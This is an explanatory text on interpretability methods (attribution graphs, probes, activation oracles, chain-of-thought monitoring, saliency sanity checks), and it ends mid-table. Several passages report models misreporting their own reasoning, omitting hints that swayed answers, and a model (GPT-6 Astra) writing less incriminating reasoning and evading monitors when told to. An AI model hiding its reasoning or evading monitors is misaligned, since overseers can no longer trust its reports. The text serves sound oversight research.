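An attention head is a coarse unit, since the same head can do unrelated jobs in different texts. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses much finer units. Unlike the work on GPT-2 small, it describes the neuron layers in detail and takes attention as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token.

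The first step is to train a replacement for the neuron layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it predicts what the neuron layers will output from a few active features, but each feature can contribute to every later layer as well as its own. For the third layer, the prediction is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁ lists the activations of the features in layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the directions that these features write into layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features.

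Letting features write to several layers shortens the graphs. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, it leaves out those steps.

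Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer test model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When they replaced all the neuron layers in the small model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of test cases. They left out tokens the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

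A replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original one. For each prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as separate error nodes, so that the output matches exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values from the original run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simply

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two.

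The effects on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, and from a "state" feature with activation 1 and weight 0.5. The effects are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so most of the total of 3.5 comes from "Dallas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the answer along all paths and removes the weakest nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. All three mattered only because the word begins with D, so the researchers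 put them in one group.

The graph still describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The last step is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a kind of activation patching that changes one identifiable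 step instead of the whole output of a head.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model writes one token at a time, they had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The graph for the word "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the model's choice of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

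They also influenced the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used different wording that suited "habit".

To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at each token in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", with "green" inserted, the model wrote of shelves of stories "vibrant and green".

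The 70% figure shows that a word represented at the line break can determine how the line ends, but it doesn't show how often the model plans when nobody interferes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. The attribution graph shows several paths running in parallel. One path estimates the size of the sum, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. Another handles only the last digits, where features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

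The last-digit path relies on "lookup table" features, which respond to particular combinations such as a 6 and a 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before the non-linear function, a feature's input is the sum of two parts, f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second. Suppose one feature responded to every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both exceed the feature's threshold. Swapping the second numbers gives f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), which have the same combined total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

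Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the model's estimate of the answer's size largely intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. The matching experiment with the final 9 should have given 92 but gave 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, not the procedure the model described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while gradient descent separately produced its method of adding. The graph is incomplete, so the model could also be using some form of carrying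 that the graph doesn't show, but its explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size.

The same lookup feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The researchers had first labeled a similar feature a detector of sums ending in 5, based on example texts alone. They corrected the label only after checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Researchers have no comparable list of cases to check for a feature about, say, refusing a request.

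### How often it works, and what is missing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they describe only a small part of the mechanism.

The most important omission is attention. A graph shows what information moves from one token to another, but not why it moves. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would probably have the same gap, since most of that circuit directs attention to the right name.

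The transcoder also misses some of the model's computation. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals and misspellings, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be decisive. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, we need to know why those features were off.

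The intervention tests are also less demanding than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the strongest effect, and kept attention fixed. The predictions were fairly good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, so a single pair of tokens can involve about 55,000 feature pairs. The extension is progress, but it doesn't usually lead to simple attention circuits because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

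Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and others. An open-source tool on PyPI, *circuit-tracer*, makes the graphs and runs interventions for models that already have transcoders.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors end up in every graph built with it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that for some tasks, the model's own neurons yield circuits as small as those made of SAE features. They attribute neurons' poor results in earlier comparisons to two choices.

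Earlier comparisons treated the numbers in a neuron layer's output vector as neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, so it mixes their contributions. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they estimate a neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another and averages the gradients along the way. It is slow, and it can be inaccurate in deep models. Their method, RelP, instead holds the non-linear parts of the model fixed, much as an attribution graph does, and needs only one gradient calculation:

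importance = change in activation × gradient with the non-linear parts fixed.

The main test was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The sentences ranged from "The parents", which takes "are", to "The athlete that the managers like", which takes a singular verb even though the nearest noun is plural. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

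The explanation is longer than a list of 200 neurons, because the connections between neurons matter too. Arora and colleagues also tried removing connections, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the preference.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, using automatically generated labels from Choi and colleagues. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", the same kinds that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer as expected for every group except "state". Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

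Agreement across two models and two methods is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they chose fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons, so the case is weak evidence of what the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. ADAG, a 2026 follow-up, automates the grouping and description.

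Ameisen and colleagues had also compared their features with neurons and found the features better on every measure, but they had set all neurons below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison would be to trace the circuit through all the neurons. Until someone does this on the same prompts, it is unclear how much a transcoder adds.

### Training networks with few connections

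Another option is to train a model to have small circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

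The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still performed well with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first neuron layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network,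 so most of their connections do something other than this task.

A circuit for closing lists led to a less obvious prediction. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger support for an explanation than the extra mention of Mary, because few people would have guessed that a model counts brackets by averaging.

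The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. At a given size, fewer connections make a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. They suggest training interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn what to look for in larger ones.

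They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write the other mark. A second task, about when a line of code should end in a colon, gave a weaker effect. Both experiments used an ordinary model with only four layers.

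In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The tests included OpenAI's sparse coding model and, for comparison, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters, so they don't show whether the same would hold in a large model.

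## Reading internal states with probes and in words

Researchers sometimes want to know only one thing about a model's state, such as whether it represents a request as harmful. They can look for the answer in the activations without working out how the model computed it. The simplest tool is a linear probe.

To build one, researchers label a set of requests as harmful or harmless, run the model on each and save its activation vector x at some layer. They then fit the formula

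p = σ(w·x + b),

where p is the probability that the request is harmful. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and training adjusts only the vector w and the number b. If x had just two entries, the result might be w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For x = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p = 0.82.

A probe's accuracy has to be measured on examples held out of its training. The shared vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one.

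If a probe is accurate on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, an activation at the end of a film review might reveal whether the reviewer used British spelling, even if the model is only judging whether the reviewer liked the film.

The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself, instead of reading it from the model. A control task tests for this. Suppose a probe recognises nouns with 95% accuracy. Researchers randomly assign one of two labels to each word in the vocabulary, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train another probe to predict the labels. If it reaches 90% on new sentences, memorising words could account for most of the noun probe's success. If it stays near 50%, the noun probe probably found something the model had computed.

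To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Their probe for each intermediate idea was the average activation over other prompts that implied it, minus the average over all the ideas.

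They then split each probe's direction into two parts. The first, which held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, combined directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular word. Swapping this part for another idea's equivalent changed the model's answer to match that idea in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the second part, which held the rest of the variance, did so in only 28%. A classifier could detect the idea from either part, so its accuracy would not reveal this difference.

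### Models that answer questions about activations

Each new question needs a new probe and new labelled examples. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to examine.

The question to the oracle includes a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at that token:

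h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at comparable strength.

Training on about a million examples with known answers made the oracle more likely to give those answers. Some examples asked about the standing instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from existing datasets, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle received the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict the text just before or after those tokens, a task that requires no labels.

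The tests were quite different from the training, which had included no activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, researchers had fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. So the oracles had learned something fairly general about reading activations. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that needs no access to activations did better. It has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

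*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text. Given an activation from the end of "The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat", it could report a negative opinion even if the examined model had formed no view of the review. The secret words are a better test because the text doesn't contain them.

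A question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that simply rewording the questions could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. These oracles had learned to answer questions from a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

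### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

The main method in the same paper, a natural language autoencoder, uses two language models to describe activations without needing a question. A describer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description is judged by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild h from it, and nobody has to supply a correct description.

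Both models start from the weights of the model under study. They first practise on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then the describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to get closer to h from the descriptions it receives. The measure of progress is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

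where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Practising on summaries gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two models trained to communicate only with each other might develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. During training, the descriptions also became more informative about questions with known answers, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

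The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contain information about what the model will do. Claude Opus 4.6, like the smaller Claude model before it, follows the line about grabbing a carrot with one that rhymes on "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation changed the rhyme to match the edited description about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

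Since the edited description contained "mouse", the change may have just promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't change the words for either kind of number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

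Many of the details in these fluent descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

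The training signal allows such errors. If the describer named that chronicle whenever a text concerned Korean history, the reconstructor could learn that the name indicates Korean history and rebuild the activation just as well. The data partly fit this explanation. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones.

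A claim about what the model suspects or intends is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading the text. It may also sound convincing only because of how the describer learned to write. Before the describer was trained to rebuild activations, it learned from practice summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in response to a prompt about what a language model must be "thinking about".

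For this reason, the descriptions are most useful as leads for other methods. In one case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

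### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues avoided a second model's prose by describing activations with single words from the examined model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the shared vector at one layer would affect the vector after the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table J for each layer. For an activation h, the scores of all the words are then

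scores = W · norm(Jh),

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into predictions.

The averaging matters because the same activation can affect the output differently in different texts. An activation for France might lead to "Paris" in one text and "euro" in another. Averaging isolates the model's general tendency to say "France" where the word fits.

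The lens gives each word a direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that are positive combinations of so few directions, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

To test whether the model reasons with these words, the researchers measured how much of "spider" and "ant" an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, random swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

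Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer. If the "ant" direction just contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original word had been weak in the J-space, as with small numbers. The model may handle these outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

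Much of what the model does continues without the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say hello in the language | Hola | Bonjour |
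| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was about equally visible in the J-space during all these tasks, and the results were similar for eight passages. A J-space reading, like a probe's, can therefore be correct and still have nothing to do with how the model does a particular task.

The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and translation and sonnet writing got much worse. Multiple-choice questions and judging the tone of a text were almost unaffected. Anthropic describes the result as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", but many people would consider some of the multiple-choice questions harder than translation.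 The paper suggests defining automatic processing as whatever survives without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing survives would be true by definition, and so uninformative.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Either those layers hold nothing that can be put into words, or the lens misses it. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and also concludes that the work doesn't settle this question.

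### The model's own account

If a model can put some of its internal state into words, one could learn about that state by asking. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's state and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summary, models can sometimes report the concept.

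In a variant of the same test, Gurnee and colleagues injected the direction for a single word, such as "lightning", while the model was reading the user's message. In most trials, the model named the injected word when it reported a thought, and "lightning" did not appear elsewhere in its answer. Injecting the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

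But the model would also name a thought when nobody had injected one. When the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected something, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already been prominent in the J-space while the model read the prompt, so the report reflected its internal state even though the claim of an injection was false. A model can therefore correctly report what it represents while misidentifying the cause. Its account of a procedure may also be entirely wrong, as when it claimed to have carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59.

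Many current models also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint added, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models did not always mention the hints that changed their answers.

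*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 open models, with six types of hint and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited them to please someone. The rates depend considerably on the classifier used to detect acknowledgements, and the questions were all multiple choice. An answer can also change by chance between two runs, in which case there is no influence for the model to acknowledge.

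Outsiders know less about the leading commercial models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic report some, but they measure faithfulness in different ways. Outside researchers have since tested 18 frontier models with the same method.

### Reasoning that developers can monitor

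A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. For example, a model might leave out half its reasons and still mention the one a monitor is looking for. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model did or why. It differs from faithfulness, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing each separately.

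On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the ordinary tests, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. Astra carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw either Astra's reasoning alone, its actions and final output alone, or everything. It scored higher both for detecting the behavior in question when it occurred and for correctly reporting when it had not.

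Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, most of the gap closed, but a gap remained in two of the tests. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Yet Astra cited the opinion in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did.

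According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. The company disputes a report in The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it chose C because of the hint, and such statements appear only when there is a hint, this is good evidence that the hint played a part. Not mentioning the hint is much weaker evidence that it played no part, because models in the hint tests often didn't mention hints that had changed their answers.

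Writing out the steps also helps a model solve some tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps replaced information the model would otherwise have held in its activations. In such cases the text is part of the computation, so a researcher can change a step and see whether the answer changes. For easier tasks, the model may not need to write anything.

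In OpenAI's tests, monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final outputs, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

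## How explanations are tested and what audits have found

A model's written reasoning can sound right and still leave out what changed the answer. Explanations that researchers extract from a network's internals can mislead in the same way. An early example was the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image or each word of a text by how much it mattered to the network's answer. A convincing map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird and leaves the branch dark.

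### Heat maps and random networks

The simplest map shows the gradient of the network's score for its answer with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose a network computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ from a two-pixel image with values (0.2, 0.9). The gradient is (3, −1), so the first pixel looks more important. Another common map multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 0.6 and −0.9, so the second pixel looks more important. Both maps are correct, but they differ because the first measures how the score responds to small changes in the image, while the second measures how much each pixel adds to the current score.

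Gradients can also miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the pixel's value. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the pixel. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the pixel's change of 2 gives the score of 1. Guided BackProp instead sets negative gradients to zero wherever they pass back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures.

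But a clean saliency map may reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal, because the procedure eventually erases everything learned in training.

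Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer and gives coarser maps. Guided BackProp maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the map, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, so a viewer could easily have missed the difference.

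In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels they had shuffled. The network got more than 95% of the training images right by memorising them but did no better than chance on new ones. Some maps for a handwritten zero still highlighted the zero. One reason is that integrated gradients, like the map that multiplies by pixel values, give every black background pixel a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out as the only part of the image that isn't black. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar images.

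Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the first test's result depends on the task. If an image contains nothing but a digit, the right map for a trained network covers the digit, and a random network's map may well cover it too, so the two maps agree even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld made images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided BackProp highlighted both halves of the image with an untrained network but only the espresso with the trained one, so it passed the test on this task.

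Yona and Greenfeld's result shows that Guided BackProp does not always ignore the network. But someone debugging an ordinary classifier would still get nearly the same map from a network that had learned nothing. They also warn that passing the test is weak evidence for a method, since both of the methods they compared passed on their tasks.

### The same test for newer tools

These image networks are long outdated, but the test also works on language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each trained model they made random versions, for example by redrawing every weight while keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They then trained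 SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models.

A language model first described each feature, as in the work on neurons. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Each feature's score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

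On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing. The scoring procedure can therefore detect some kinds of meaninglessness, but it can't reliably distinguish an untrained network from a trained one.

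A random transformer can score well because it still treats different words differently. If "tree" always enters the network as the same vector, the random layers turn it into other vectors that still carry information about the word. An SAE can find this information, and "the word tree" is then an accurate description of the feature, even though the transformer was never trained.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes trained models from random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activations over different tokens, which is low when the feature responds to one token and high when it responds to many. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models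 it tended to stay low. So the SAEs probably did find learned features in the trained models that could not be detected from the usual scores.

The problem is worse in some models than in others. In the smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap for their one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to any rare symbol in the input.

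In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In some versions the feature directions stayed random, and in others the pattern of active features stayed random. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
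| Detecting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
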